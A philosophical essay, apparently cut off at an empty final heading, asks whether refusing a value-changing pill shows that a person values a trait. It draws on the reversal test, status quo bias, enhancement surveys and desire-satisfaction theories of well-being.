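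She may also doubt that playing would do her any good once she had stopped wanting to. As *The Desire Machine* notes, some theories of well-being imply that people don't benefit from a thing while they don't desire it. If Ines believes this, she could refuse the pill for her own future good, even with the contract signed. To rule out this motive, we have to add that she will come to love something else, such as gardening, that will do her as much good as music does now.

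People may also accept a change that keeps the object safe because they value the object far more than the trait. A mother might take a pill that ended her love for her son if this were the only way to save his life. Taking it wouldn't show that she hadn't valued him.

Suppose that, by Ines's present desires, a year without playing counts as a loss of 10. If she refuses the pill, she is certain to play. If she takes it, she will play only if her husband talks her into it, which has a 10 per cent chance of happening. If she wants to play whether or not she keeps wanting to, the expected loss from taking the pill is 0.9 × 10 = 9, so she refuses.

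Now suppose her desire is conditional, so a year without playing counts as a loss only if she wants to play that year. If she refuses the pill, she wants to play and does. If she takes it, she may not play, but she won't want to. The loss is 0 either way, so she is indifferent.

Finally, suppose that her desire to play is unconditional and that she also wants to keep loving music for its own sake. Losing that love counts as a further loss of 3. The table shows her expected loss in each case and includes another column for the pill combined with the ten-year contract.

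| What Ines wants | Refuses the pill | Takes the pill and probably stops playing | Takes the pill but is certain to go on playing |
|---|---|---|---|
| To play, if she still wants to | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| To play, whether or not she still wants to | 0 | 9 | 0 |
| To play, whether or not she still wants to, and to go on loving music | 0 | 12 | 3 |

If the pill would probably stop her playing, she refuses it on either of the last two descriptions, so we can't tell from her refusal whether she cares about the trait. If she is certain to keep playing even after taking it, she refuses only if she also wants to keep loving music.

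A conditional desire can even give Ines a reason to take the pill. If there were a 20 per cent chance that arthritis would stop her playing while she still wanted to, keeping the desire would have an expected loss of 0.2 × 10 = 2, and losing it would have none. Someone who reasoned this way about all her desires might end up in the imaginary machine in *The Desire Machine*, which makes people want whatever actually happens.

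### Preferring what one already has

Ines may also refuse because she is used to music. *The Reversal Test* (Bostrom and Ord, 2006) describes an experiment in which researchers gave students either a decorated mug or a large bar of chocolate, at random, and then invited them to swap. About half should have received the gift they liked less, but around 90 per cent kept what they had. If people are this reluctant to give up a mug they have owned for a few minutes, it isn't surprising that Ines won't give up a passion she has had since childhood.

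Bostrom and Ord count a preference for the status quo as a bias only if it is a mistake, and they accept that the students may have grown fond of their mugs. Researchers also asked Californian electricity customers to choose among six combinations of price and reliability, and Bostrom and Ord think fondness is a less likely explanation of those answers. Of the customers with a reliable supply, 60.2 per cent chose to keep it, and 5.7 per cent chose the cheaper, less reliable service that the other customers had. Of those other customers, 58.3 per cent chose to keep their unreliable service, and only 5.8 per cent chose the reliable one. Customers who often lost power may have bought generators, but this seems unlikely to explain such a large difference.

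Their reversal test is a way of detecting the bias in opinions about anything that varies by degree. If someone thinks it would be bad to increase a quantity, we ask her whether it would be good to reduce it. If she thinks that would be bad too, she has to explain why no change to the quantity could improve matters. Few of the possible levels are better than those on either side, so if she can't explain why the present level is one of them, we have reason to suspect status quo bias.

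Suppose the surgeon has one pill that would weaken Ines's love of music, so that she would want to play for 12 hours a week instead of 15, and another that would strengthen it, so that she would want to play for 18. If she refuses both, she has to explain why 15 is better than 12 or 18. She might say that a stronger love of music would leave her too little time for her daughter, and that a weaker one would leave the quartet under-rehearsed. Bostrom and Ord also accept two other reasons for refusing: the burden of changing over, if it is large enough, and risk, if the likely losses outweigh the likely gains. If all Ines can say is that she would rather stay as she is, her refusal is poor evidence that she values the current strength of her love of music.

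Costs and risks are hard to estimate, and status quo bias can affect the estimates, so Bostrom and Ord add a double reversal test. They imagine that a poison in the water supply is about to cause everyone mild brain damage, and that a safe therapy would permanently raise people's intelligence by just enough to compensate. It seems obvious that people should have the therapy. Many years later, the poison is about to disappear, which will make everyone cleverer than they were at the start. It would be absurd to add more poison to prevent this. The result is the same as if people had had the therapy without ever being poisoned, so Bostrom and Ord conclude that the therapy would be good in that case too.

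In a similar case involving a loss, suppose a hormone makes Ines's love of music grow until she neglects her daughter, and she takes a pill that permanently weakens it to its old level. Years later the hormone subsides, and her love of music starts to fall below that level. If she lets it fall, it is hard to see why she would have refused the same pill when she was well. If she asks the surgeon to stop the fall, reluctance to interfere with herself can't be her only motive, though she might still be clinging to the level she is used to.

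Neither test helps much with the pill that ends her love of music. Bostrom and Ord say that the reversal test gives a less definite verdict on very large changes, because a wide range of levels is more likely to contain the best one. Exchanging a love of music for a love of bottle caps isn't a change of level, so it has no opposite. Clarke (2016) argues that the reversal test is useful in fewer circumstances than Bostrom and Ord recognise, and that they overlook a way for defenders of the status quo to answer it.

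Nebel (2015), in *Status Quo Bias, Rationality, and Conservatism about Value*, suggests a check that doesn't require a scale. We ask whether a person would still prefer an option if she learned that it wasn't the status quo. Ines could imagine learning that she had collected bottle caps all her life until last month, when the surgeon gave her a love of music and false memories. If she would then ask for the bottle caps back, she was being loyal to whatever she started with. If she would keep the music, she may still just prefer whatever she has now. To avoid this problem, we could ask what she hopes her baby niece will grow up to love, since the niece has no passions yet and so there is no status quo to prefer.

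### Attachment to what already exists

The philosopher G. A. Cohen thought that favouring what exists is not always a mistake. As Nebel states Cohen's principle, we have reason to preserve existing valuable things even when we could replace them with things of equal or greater value. Nebel illustrates it with the story of Job. God lets Satan kill Job's children and later gives him ten more, but the new children don't make up for the loss of the old ones. Cohen thought that we should care about valuable things as the particular things they are, and not just about how much value there is. Stronger reasons can still outweigh the reason to preserve them.

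On this principle, Ines has a reason to keep her love of music even if a love of gardening would be just as good. Nebel accepts that this kind of preference is status quo bias, because Ines wouldn't have it if music weren't already part of her life. But he argues that the bias is sometimes fully rational. It can also pass the reversal test, since a change in either direction might damage something valuable.

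Nebel also argues that people who think all our reasons depend on our preferences can't plausibly call the bias irrational. They might say that fuller information would cure it, but economists have found it in cases that missing information doesn't seem to explain. They might call it arbitrary, but the natural defence of that charge is that nothing about the status quo counts in its favour. That is a claim about what is worth preferring, and on their view, what is worth preferring depends on what people prefer.

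Cohen's principle doesn't protect every habit. Nebel imagines a genie who could switch Britain to driving on the right without any cost or confusion, and he expects many people to say that custom alone would give Parliament no reason to prefer the left. So if the principle justifies Ines's refusal, that is because her love of music is valuable and not merely familiar.

Cohen's principle is about what we have reason to preserve, but a related view supports treating refusal as evidence of valuing. Quigley (2024), in *Conservatism and Justified Attachment*, reports Scheffler's view that valuing a thing involves a disposition to preserve it. If so, we should expect a person who values music to be reluctant to exchange it for something equally good. But Quigley argues that people also become attached to things of fairly neutral value that happen to be part of their lives. Ines has drunk from the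 same chipped mug for ten years and would turn down a better one. She sees nothing special in the mug, so on Watson's view she doesn't value it, although she seems to care about it a little.

Some people value an activity but aren't much inclined to preserve what it produces. Quigley discusses Scheffler's example of Jill, a painter who wants to make new pictures and isn't very interested in preserving art. He adds that she might destroy one of her own pictures to make another that she knows won't be as good.

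Quigley also holds that attachment survives the loss of its object and fades only gradually, which suggests another question for Ines. Suppose somebody will slip the pill into her tea tonight, and tomorrow she will be perfectly content without music. She can leave the surgeon a letter now, telling him whether to change her back. She has no reason to write it if she favours only whatever state she is in, so if she would write it, she is attached to music in particular.

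### Fear of the pill

Many people would refuse simply because they didn't trust the pill. The surgeon promises Ines that it will change only one thing, but she may not believe him, even if we tell her to assume there are no side effects. We could test this by offering her another of his pills, one that only makes coriander taste pleasant. If she refuses that too, her refusal of the music pill is very weak evidence that she values music.

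Someone who refuses a change may also be wrong about what it would be like. Sotala (2010), in *You cannot be mistaken about (not) wanting to wirehead*, argues that a person who doesn't want something, tries it and then wants it wasn't mistaken before, because trying it changed what she wants. One commenter objected that someone who avoids sushi and then discovers that he loves it surely was mistaken, and another pointed out that such a person had expected to dislike it. Sotala allows for this kind of mistake because he distinguishes what people want from what they will like. If Ines refuses the bottle-cap operation because she imagines being bored every evening, her prediction is wrong, since the operation would make collecting absorbing to her.

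Or she may think that she wouldn't survive. If she believes that somebody else will wake up in her place, she is refusing the pill to avoid dying, and people try to avoid dying whatever they value. Bostrom and Ord raise the possibility that a sufficiently radical enhancement would turn someone into a different person, which might be bad for the person who existed before. They also point out that children change profoundly as they grow up, and we don't think this is bad for them. To interpret Ines's refusal, we need to know only whether she expects to survive. We can ask her that, and also whether she would take a pill to cure her lifelong shyness. If she would, she can't think that every large change of character is fatal.

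### Accepting a loss and refusing a cure

People can agree to lose something they value. Suppose arthritis has ended Ines's playing, and she misses it so badly that she leaves the room when she hears a cello on the radio. She might take the pill to stop the pain of missing it. She would be doing so because music matters so much to her, so it would be a mistake to treat her acceptance as evidence that it doesn't.

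Nebel discusses a less extreme case from the philosopher Dale Dorsey. Erin spends years trying to become a great dancer. After many rejections, she takes up painting and changes her preferences to avoid further frustration and regret. Her readiness to give up the old preference doesn't show that dancing had meant little to her. Nebel points out that a preference can be good for a person to have even if what she prefers isn't better than the alternative. Similarly, Ines can have good reason to get rid of a painful desire without thinking less of what she desires.

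The opposite failure occurs when a person refuses to lose something she doesn't seem to value. Sotala imagines rewiring someone so that she is in excruciating pain but does everything she can to stay in pain. If the pain stopped, she would compulsively try to get it back. She would therefore refuse an offer to undo the rewiring. Sotala uses the case to argue against the idea that we may change people as long as they approve afterwards. He adds that rewiring could make someone enjoy every minute of an experience and still want it to stop.

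Whether this is a counterexample depends on what valuing is. If the woman seeks pain for its own sake, it is one of her ultimate preferences, and on the simplest view she values it. She is then like the rats that kept returning to the electrified rod. If she sees nothing good in the pain and wouldn't mourn its loss, then on the views that require judgement or caring she doesn't value it, and her refusal is only a symptom of the compulsion.

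But the surgeon could also convince her that suffering is noble and make her dread a life without it. It would then be plausible that she values her pain, much as Ines values bottle caps after the bottle-cap operation. Ines, too, would refuse to be changed back. Something similar can happen without surgery. Nebel cites the economist Amartya Sen's observation that people living under domination may adapt their preferences to cope with it, and adds that in extreme cases they may come to prefer being dominated. He thinks that such a preference is irrational and doesn't settle what is good for them. It could still be sincere, and a person who had it might turn down her freedom. At best, her refusal would be evidence of what she valued at the time, not of whether it was worth valuing.

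### A better question

We would learn more from several offers than from one. The surgeon should approach Ines when she is well and not trying to escape from anything. He should tell her that she will go on playing and teaching as well as before, that she will come to love gardening as much as she now loves music, that she will be just as happy, and that nobody who depends on her will be worse off. He should check that she believes all this and expects to wake up as herself.

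He should then offer her three pills, one that makes coriander taste pleasant, one that ends her taste for coffee and one that ends her love of music. In one version of each offer, nothing happens unless she takes the pill. In the other, the change happens overnight unless she asks him to prevent it. Suppose she accepts the coriander and coffee changes in both versions, perhaps for a small payment, but gives up a year's income in both to keep her love of music. This would be good evidence that she wants to keep loving music for its own sake and doesn't just object to being changed.

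On Lewis's account, that is enough to show that she values music. On Watson's, we would also have to ask her whether a love of music is part of a good life or only something she is fond of, like her mug. On Scheffler's, we would also have to ask whether the thought of losing it grieves her now, even though she knows she wouldn't miss it.

We would learn less from the offers about how much she values music itself, apart from her love of it. To find that out, the surgeon should make her choose between the two. She can keep her love of music, but her quartet will break up and her pupils will give up their instruments. Or she can take a pill that ends her love of music, and the quartet and pupils will all flourish. If she takes the pill, she may value music more than a woman who refuses it.

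## What people say when offered a pill that would change them

The surgeon's pills aren't available, but researchers have asked thousands of people whether they would take similar ones. Most of the imaginary pills in these surveys would improve the person who took them, for example by sharpening their memory or making them kinder, but people still turn many of them down. In the best-known surveys, people are most reluctant to improve the traits they think make them who they are. This suggests that they treasure those traits, but there are several other explanations, which some later surveys support.

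### From reflexes to kindness

*Preferences for Enhancement Pharmaceuticals* (Riis, Simmons and Goodwin, 2008) reports four studies of whether young, healthy people would take drugs to enhance their own social, emotional and cognitive traits. Participants considered 19 traits, including abilities as well as traits of character. They rated how fundamental each was to a person's identity and said whether they would be willing to enhance it.

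Mind Hacks' *Fearing pharmaceutical modifications* gives the full ranking of traits by how fundamental they seemed. Reflexes ranked lowest, followed by rote memory, wakefulness, foreign language ability, maths ability, memory for events, concentration and musical ability. Absent-mindedness, self-control and creativity were in the middle. Above them were emotional recovery, relaxation, social comfort, motivation, mood, self-confidence, empathy and, at the top, kindness. The low rank of musical ability might surprise Ines, but it is a skill, and the list didn't include a love of music.

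People were less willing to enhance traits that seemed more fundamental. *Putting a Price on Empathy* (Carter, 2015) gives figures for three of the traits.

| Trait | Score for importance to identity | Willing to enhance it |
|---|---|---|
| Kindness | 1.39 | 9% |
| Empathy | 1.38 | 13% |
| Social comfort | 0.71 | 26% |

Of the traits on the list, people were least willing to enhance kindness and empathy. The concern they mentioned most often was authenticity. Moral disapproval did not seem to explain their refusals. Riis and colleagues found that people who considered an enhancement morally acceptable were much more likely to want it legal, but moral acceptability did not strongly predict whether they would take it themselves.

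The ranking alone doesn't explain why people refuse, because kindness differs from reflexes in many ways. Kindness is a moral trait, for instance, and people are embarrassed to admit they lack it, while few mind admitting to a poor memory. A commenter on Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson's blog, suggested that for traits like kindness, "I desire to enhance" comes close to "I admit a deficit."

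Another of the four studies is more informative because it changed only the wording of an advertisement, which presented a drug as either enhancing or enabling the fundamental self. The enabling version made people more interested in enhancing a fundamental trait, and they no longer preferred to enhance less fundamental ones. Riis and colleagues point out that the makers of the antidepressant Paxil had already used the slogan "Paxil gets you back to being you". The researchers thought it could reassure depressed patients but also tempt healthy people to ask for a prescription.

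The fundamental trait in this study was social comfort, the tendency to feel at ease when meeting new people. The drug would change participants' social comfort whatever the advertisement said, so the slogan should have made little difference if they were trying to protect their present level. They seem to have been more worried about becoming someone else. The enabling slogan may have suggested that they were already sociable underneath and that the drug would only let this show.

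Carter doubts that the same wording would work for kindness or empathy. People rated social comfort about half as important to identity as those traits, and more of them were willing to enhance it to begin with. We would need to run the same experiment with a kindness pill to find out.

### Two attempts with new questions

Cabrera, Fitz and Reiner (2014), in *Reasons for Comfort and Discomfort with Pharmacological Enhancement*, surveyed 1,408 people in Canada and the United States. Each participant read about a person who took a pill to enhance one of twelve things, such as attention, mood or creativity, and said how comfortable they were with it. People were more comfortable with a pill for creativity than with one for mood. They tended to be less comfortable the more they thought a pill changed core features of the person, but the correlation was modest.

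Survey participants who were uncomfortable with the pill overwhelmingly said that the person didn't need it, and a smaller number worried about safety. Gizmodo's *If You Could Take a Pill to Improve Your Creativity, Would You?* took the survey to show how much people care about identity, but these explanations suggest something less dramatic. Participants were also judging somebody else's use of the pill. People may be comfortable with others taking a drug that they would never take themselves, so the result is consistent with the finding of Riis and colleagues but doesn't replicate it.

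Medaglia, Yaden and colleagues (2018), in *Moral attitudes and willingness to induce cognitive enhancement and repair*, replaced the pill with an imaginary brain-stimulation device called Ceremode, which could improve one function at a time without side effects. They took the eight most and eight least fundamental functions from the earlier ranking and called them "core" and "peripheral". Of the 894 people in the final sample, 449 rated how likely they would be to use the device on themselves and 445 how likely they would be to use it on others, from 1 (extremely unlikely) to 5 (extremely likely). Each person rated every function twice, once for enhancing it in a healthy person and once for repairing it after a brain injury.

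Overall, people were no less willing to change core functions than peripheral ones. The difference was 0.006 of a point, statistically indistinguishable from zero. Medaglia and colleagues did not find the reluctance that earlier researchers had found with drugs, and suggest that people may think differently about brain stimulation because it is less familiar.

But that figure combines two groups who answered differently. In the statistical model that separates them, people deciding for others rated core functions 0.179 of a point higher than peripheral ones. For people deciding for themselves, the difference was 0.344 lower, so they rated core functions 0.165 of a point below peripheral ones. The two differences nearly cancel out in the overall figure. People do seem to have been slightly more reluctant to change core functions than peripheral ones in themselves, as Riis and colleagues would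 have predicted.

That sixth of a point may not mean much. It covers repair as well as enhancement, and refusing to have one's kindness repaired after an injury would hardly protect the kindness that remains. Medaglia and colleagues also told participants that the device was in short supply and asked them to use the whole scale, so a low rating may only mean that participants gave other functions higher priority. The core functions also included mood and relaxation, which many people would be glad to have more of.

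People were more willing to change core functions in others than in themselves. Perhaps they were protecting their own identities and didn't feel the same need to protect a stranger's. But they may also have thought that they were already kind enough and that other people should be kinder.

### Kind enough already

Sun and Goodwin (2020), in *Do People Want to Be More Moral?*, asked 800 people to rate their own personality traits and say how much they wanted to change each one, without asking them to decide about a drug. Another 958 people who knew the participants well rated them on the same traits and said how much they wanted them to change. Participants wanted to change moral traits, such as honesty, compassion and fairness, less than traits such as anxiety, sociability and productiveness. The people who knew them also had less desire for them to change their moral traits.

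The acquaintances' answers are hard to explain if people are protecting their own identities. If Ines's friend doesn't particularly want Ines to be more honest, it can't be because the friend is afraid of losing herself. She may be fond of Ines as she is, but she may also think that Ines is honest enough and that everyone would be more relieved if Ines worried less.

*What's In It for Me?*, a later paper, tests several explanations for why people neglect moral improvement. It reports four preregistered studies (the researchers recorded their plans in advance) with 252, 110, 303 and 301 British participants. According to the paper, the reason is not that people think moral traits are harder to change. It also doesn't seem to be that they see these traits as more or less causally central, which roughly means responsible for more or fewer of a person's other features.

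Two other explanations did better. People saw fewer faults in their moral traits than in their other traits, and they expected moral improvement to do less for their own well-being. They thought becoming more moral would improve their lives, but that becoming less anxious or more efficient would do more to make them happy or help them achieve their goals.

This can be reconciled with Sun and Goodwin's finding that people had less desire for moral change, even allowing for their current level of each trait, because people may rate themselves equally on two traits but see only one as a fault. A man may rate both his honesty and his calmness at 6 out of 10, and think he is honest enough but not nearly calm enough. Sun and Goodwin also found that people's desire for moral change depended less on their current levels than their desire for other changes did. People low in honesty were therefore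 less keen to improve it than we might expect from how anxious people feel about their anxiety.

*How and Why People Want to Be More Moral* (2023) describes two preregistered studies in which 1,818 participants each named one change that would make them more moral. They most often wanted to be more compassionate. The strongest predictor of their motivation to change was how much they expected the change to improve their own well-being, rather than how much they thought it would benefit others.

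These results make it much harder to infer from a refusal that someone values a trait. Suppose Ines and her brother-in-law both rate their own kindness at 7 out of 10 and think that 7 is about right. Both turn down a pill that would raise it to 9. Then each is offered a holiday in return for taking a pill that would lower it to 4. Ines is appalled and refuses, but her brother-in-law accepts. Ines values her kindness and he doesn't, but they would give the same answer in a survey that offered only the first pill.

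They might also refuse the first pill because they think it would make them kinder in situations that don't call for it. Another commenter on Hanson's blog at first imagined becoming kinder by a fixed amount in every encounter, including those where he was already as kind as he should be. When he instead imagined becoming more sensitive to occasions that call for kindness, the enhancement sounded like a great idea to him. A better memory doesn't raise this problem as much, which may be partly why people are more willing to accept one.

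Carter draws a stronger conclusion from the low figures for kindness and empathy. Some philosophers have proposed that governments reward people, for example with lower taxes, for taking drugs that improve their morals. Carter argues that this could be a taboo trade-off, in which someone compares an ordinary good such as money with something sacred. If people think kindness is too fundamental to enhance, they may consider it priceless and be outraged by the offer of a tax cut. But refusing to enhance a trait doesn't show that people consider it priceless. Carter herself suggests at the start of her paper that most people might not volunteer because they wouldn't think they needed the drug.

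Identity may still matter. The advertising experiment changed people's answers while keeping the trait the same. Neither contentment with a trait nor low expectations of it would easily explain that change. People may also see few faults in their moral traits partly because they value them and have worked at them. But when people refuse to become kinder and give no reason, it is about as likely to be because they are satisfied with themselves as because they love kindness.

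### Objections to the pill itself

A person who refuses a kindness pill may want to be kinder but dislike the idea of using a pill to do it. Hanson suggested that people don't want to improve the traits they identify with. Philosophy Etc (2009), a philosophy blog, objected that most people see an important difference between artificial enhancement and natural improvement. Someone who won't take a drug for empathy may be willing to read novels or volunteer.

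*Public attitudes towards moral enhancement* describes an experiment that varied the method of enhancement but kept the trait the same. Participants imagined their own child as either the bully or the victim in a case of school bullying, where the bully was offered a programme to increase empathy. The programme was a daily pill for four weeks for some participants and a daily video game for others. *What drives public attitudes towards moral bioenhancement and why it matters* reviews the experiment and reports that the 293 participants, in the United States, disapproved of the pill but were open to the video game. They therefore can't have been objecting simply to an increase in empathy.

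Dislike of drugs can't explain everything either, since Sun and Goodwin found little desire for moral change even when no drug was involved. But because of that dislike, the price a person turns down can mislead us. In *Human Enhancement Technologies*, Immordino, Macis and colleagues (2026) presented 5,556 American adults with one imaginary technology each. It was an implant or a genetic treatment with a cosmetic, health or productivity benefit. The researchers randomly varied whether it restored or enhanced a capacity, and whether its possible side effects were mild or severe.

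About 53 per cent of people said they would adopt the technology. Describing it as an enhancement lowered that figure by about 5 percentage points, as much as severe side effects did. In the health and productivity scenarios, Immordino and colleagues also asked those who refused how large the benefit would have to be to change their minds. About 28 per cent of all participants in those scenarios would not adopt the technology at any level of benefit. Such refusal was about 9 percentage points more common when the technology was an enhancement, whereas severe side effects made a difference of only 3.5 points. Those who refused outright were much more likely than the others to write about moral limits, human nature and dependence.

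None of these technologies would have changed anyone's character. People who turn down higher productivity at any price presumably do so because they have something like a rule against enhancement, not because they treasure their present rate of work. If Ines has a rule against altering healthy people, she would have refused a year's income whatever the pill did, so her refusal is weaker evidence that she valued her love of music than it seemed.

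### Waking up in the machine

The philosopher Felipe De Brigard looked for status quo bias using another imaginary offer. In the 1970s, Robert Nozick imagined an experience machine that would give people whatever pleasant experiences they liked while they floated in a tank. Most people say they wouldn't plug in, and many philosophers have concluded from this that people value being in touch with reality, not just enjoyable experiences.

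In *If You Like It, Does It Matter If It's Real?* (2010), De Brigard asked students to imagine learning that they had been plugged into an experience machine by mistake and that nothing in their lives so far had been real. They could return to their real lives, or stay and have their memory of learning about the machine erased. If people refuse to plug in because they value reality, nearly all should want to leave. Only about half did when they were told nothing about their real lives, and about half did when told they were really rich artists living in Monaco. When told they were really in a prison cell, a large majority chose to stay.

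The students seem to have preferred reality partly because it was the life they had. That isn't necessarily a mistake. A student who stays may be thinking of her mother and her friends. If she thinks those relationships have value even in a machine, G. A. Cohen's principle that we have reason to preserve existing valuable things might support her choice. The prison version is weaker evidence than the others, since anyone might prefer a pleasant illusion to a cell without being biased towards it.

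De Brigard's students chose between lives, not traits, but the same change to the story would improve the surveys about pills. The surveys could ask people to imagine learning that their kindness had always come from a drug in the water, and that without it they would be a little less kind, or a little kinder. Someone who wants to keep the drug in both cases is probably attached to the level of kindness she is used to. This question is a version of Bostrom and Ord's reversal test, and it would be easy to ask the people who refused to enhance their empathy.

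### Offers to take a trait away

A few surveys ask about removing something that people already have. Harlan Hahn and Todd Belt (2004) asked disability activists what they thought of a cure. In *Homosexualities* (1978), Alan Bell and Martin Weinberg asked gay men and lesbians in the San Francisco area whether they wished they had been given a pill at birth that would make them heterosexual, and whether they would want one now.

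The two versions of Bell and Weinberg's question test different things. A pill at birth would have taken nothing from anyone's existing life, whereas a pill now might end a man's relationship with his long-term partner and lose him most of his friends. If he wishes he had been given the pill at birth but would refuse it today, he may be protecting his partner and their life together rather than his orientation. If he would refuse both, that explanation is less likely, although he may find it hard to consider the pill at birth without thinking of everyone he has met since.

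Stigma affects the answers to both questions. When Bell and Weinberg did their interviews, around 1970, sex between men was a crime in California and American psychiatrists still classified homosexuality as a disorder. A man who saw nothing wrong with loving men might still have wanted the pill because he was tired of being afraid of the police, just as Ines made her choice after her arthritis because missing music was painful.

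Stigma can also push people towards refusing. Someone who has spent her life hearing that she needs a cure may refuse one partly because accepting would sound like agreeing. The activists Hahn and Belt surveyed had more reason than most to feel this way, so we shouldn't assume that other disabled people would answer as they did. The activists may still have been sincere, since campaigning may have taught them to value something they used to be ashamed of. But we can't tell from a survey that covers only a cure whether someone who refuses loves being as she is or objects to the question.

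The simplest remedy is to ask about the pill again, supposing that the stigma has gone. A gay man could imagine a country where nobody cared whom he loved, and a wheelchair user could imagine a city without steps. If they would take the pill now but not in the imagined place, their reason for taking it is how others treat them. Bell and Weinberg's second question could also say more about what the pill leaves unchanged, for example by promising that a man would keep his friends.

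The word "cure" is also too broad. An autistic woman may have a consuming interest in railway timetables and also find supermarkets unbearably loud. A survey that offers her one pill for autism makes her accept or refuse both changes together. She might gladly take a pill that dealt with the noise and be horrified by one that ended her interest in timetables. A deaf man might like to hear his daughter's voice and still refuse a pill that would make him forget how to sign. We would learn far more about what each of them values by offering the two changes separately than by asking any number of people about both at once.

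### Answers that cost nothing

Surveys of ordinary traits ask whether people want more empathy or a better memory, but hardly ever what they would accept in return for less. Researchers could easily ask the same participants to consider a pill that made them slightly kinder, one that made them slightly less kind and one that ended their kindness, with the same payment for each. If participants were merely content with their kindness, some should accept a small reduction. Those who treasured it should refuse, and should also be upset by the thought of losing it entirely.

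Even then, they would only be imagining the pill, so they would give up nothing by refusing it and wouldn't have to swallow it if they accepted. Immordino and colleagues note that experiments with real stakes are difficult or impossible in this field, because the technologies are often irreversible or don't yet exist. But some people do face real choices. Antidepressants, for example, may alter a patient's moods and how she responds to other people. Before she starts one, a researcher could ask her which changes would make her stop, then see whether she stops when they happen.

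If she does stop taking the drug, and says that she missed being moved by her children, we will have better evidence than people's answers about an imaginary pill could give us. If she carries on, her choice will be harder to interpret. She may have found that she never cared about the lost trait as much as she thought, or she may have cared about it a great deal until the drug changed that too.

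## Would the change be good for the person, and by whose values?

When Ines refuses a pill, she presumably thinks it would be bad for her, but she may be wrong. On the desire-satisfaction theory of well-being, almost any of the surgeon's changes could be good for her if it left her with strong desires that were easy to satisfy. In the standard version of the theory, which Yu (2022) gives in *Hidden Desires*, each satisfied desire makes a person's life go better and each frustrated desire makes it go worse, with stronger desires counting for more. A desire is satisfied when what she wants comes about, whatever she feels.

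The theory appeals to people who think nobody but Ines can set the standard for her life. But desires and the world can come to match in two ways. Ines can practise until she plays as well as she wants to, or she can come to want to play only as well as she already does. In *Prudence*, Bricker (2014) accepts both. He thinks prudent people act to get what they want and, whenever possible, make themselves want what they get. He then asks whose standards we should use to judge which life is best.

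### Satisfaction made easy

In 2006 the philosopher Richard Arneson imagined a pill that would change his tastes immediately and without hardship. In the example, he is married to Sam, committed to particular friends and relatives, and devoted to philosophy and mountain biking. The pill would remove these desires and leave him wanting only casual sex, sectarian sermons, mindless work and television. He knows he would be better satisfied over his lifetime if he took it.

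The new life sounds squalid, which may be why we recoil from it. St. Jules changes the example in *Utilitarianism and the replaceability of desires and attachments* so that the pill gives Arneson a single desire, to know more about the world. He leaves Sam and spends his days happily reading about science, living modestly off savings or undemanding work. He has no false beliefs about his situation, and he would have had a happy and fulfilling life without the pill. The desire-satisfaction theory still implies that he should take it, because he would gain more satisfaction than he would lose. John Rawls complained that views of this sort turn us into "bare persons", ready to drop any loyalty for a more satisfying one.

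Derek Parfit described a drug that gives a person an extremely strong desire every morning for another injection. The injections are neither pleasant nor painful, and he will never run short. He would rather not be an addict, but his cravings are stronger than that desire, and he satisfies every one of them. If we judge his life by adding up his satisfied desires, weighted by strength, the drug makes it better. Yet hardly anyone would want the drug, even though it would deprive them of nothing else.

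The desire machine goes further than either drug. In Forrester's *The Desire Machine*, minor neurosurgery makes people want everything that happens. With no frustrated desires, they lose all motivation to change anything and become lethargic. A desire theorist can explain what is wrong with Nozick's experience machine, because people in it don't get what they want. That explanation doesn't work for the desire machine, because its users do get what they want.

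Zinke, in *Two Ways to Satisfy (and No Way to Satisfy Utilitarians)*, describes a similar device that deletes every unsatisfied preference and then adds the strongest possible preferences for whatever is already the case. If the last dinosaur died on a Tuesday, for example, the user will strongly prefer that it did. Zinke asks what we morally ought to do if our only aim is to satisfy as many preferences as possible, and it seems to follow that we should plug in everyone else too. People have second-order preferences against such interference, but the machine can change those first, so that by the time it reaches a person's love of music, she no longer minds losing it.

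### Judging by the values before and the values after

To compare the standards, suppose the surgeon offers Ines the bottle-cap operation, and we can measure from 0 to 10 how much she wants each life at different times.

| Who is judging | A life of music | A life of bottle caps |
|---|---|---|
| Ines at fourteen | 9 | 1 |
| Ines today | 8 | 2 |
| Ines in ten years, without the operation | 7 | 1 |
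| Ines in ten years, with the operation | 2 | 10 |

She should refuse the operation by the values she has before it, because she wants music with strength 8 and bottle caps with strength 2. A desire theorist can build this standard into the theory of well-being. *From the Perspective of Prudence, Is It Just as Reasonable to Change* (Heathwood 2024) cites an account that Henry Sidgwick discussed, on which a person's future good is what he would want now if he accurately foresaw and vividly imagined where each course would lead.

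But as we saw with Ines's coffee, nearly every desire counts against its own removal, so by this standard children would do best never to grow up. At five, Ines wanted above all to live in a tree with her cousin. Judged by that desire, an adult life of rehearsals and school meetings is a failure. Foresight wouldn't help much, since a five-year-old who accurately foresaw the meetings would like them no better. Yet nobody thinks it was a mistake for Ines to outgrow that desire.

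Judging by the values she has afterwards avoids this result, but it doesn't immediately settle what she should do, because she will prefer music if she refuses the operation and bottle caps if she accepts it. Forrester considers breaking such ties by asking which desire is easier to satisfy. Someone who could acquire a desire either to go to Mars or to take up woodworking seems to have reason to choose woodworking. But if easily satisfied desires are better, then desires the world has already satisfied are better still, and it would be best of all to want everything that happens, so this way of breaking ties leads to the desire machine.

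### How much each possible self wants her own life

Sometimes a person knows that she will regret whatever she does. *Prudence for changing selves* (Bykvist 2006) gives the example of someone who will prefer being unmarried if she marries and will prefer being married if she doesn't. Bykvist argues that her choice should depend on how she would feel about each life while leading it, not on how she would feel about a life she never led.

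Suppose Ines's cousin Marta is in this position. If she marries, she will want her married life with strength 6 and think wistfully of single life with strength 8. If she stays single, she will want her single life with strength 3 and marriage with strength 9. On Bykvist's proposal, we ignore the 8 and the 9 because they measure her feelings about lives she isn't leading. We compare the 6 with the 3 and conclude that she should marry.

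A harder case helps explain why he ignores those comparisons. Marta would prefer marriage to single life whichever she chose. If she married, she would hate her life but think single life would be even worse. If she stayed single, she would love her life but think marriage would be even better. Bykvist thinks she should obviously stay single. In a companion paper, *Well-Being and Changing Preferences*, he warns of incoherence if preferences determine which life is better for someone and desires determine which life is good for her. Marriage would then be better for Marta, since she would prefer it either way, but it would also be bad for her while single life would be good, and a bad life can't be better than a good one.

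Bykvist's proposal works well for Marta, who has to live with one set of feelings or the other. For Ines, though, it means comparing 7 with 10 and having the operation. How much she wants music today matters only as a guide to how much she will want it later. The proposal also seems to favour the desire machine, since nobody could want her own life more than someone who wants everything in it as it is. We could reply that wanting a life is different from not objecting to it, and that people in the machine are too listless to want anything very much. But in Zinke's version, their preferences are as strong as possible.

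### Weighing past, present and future selves

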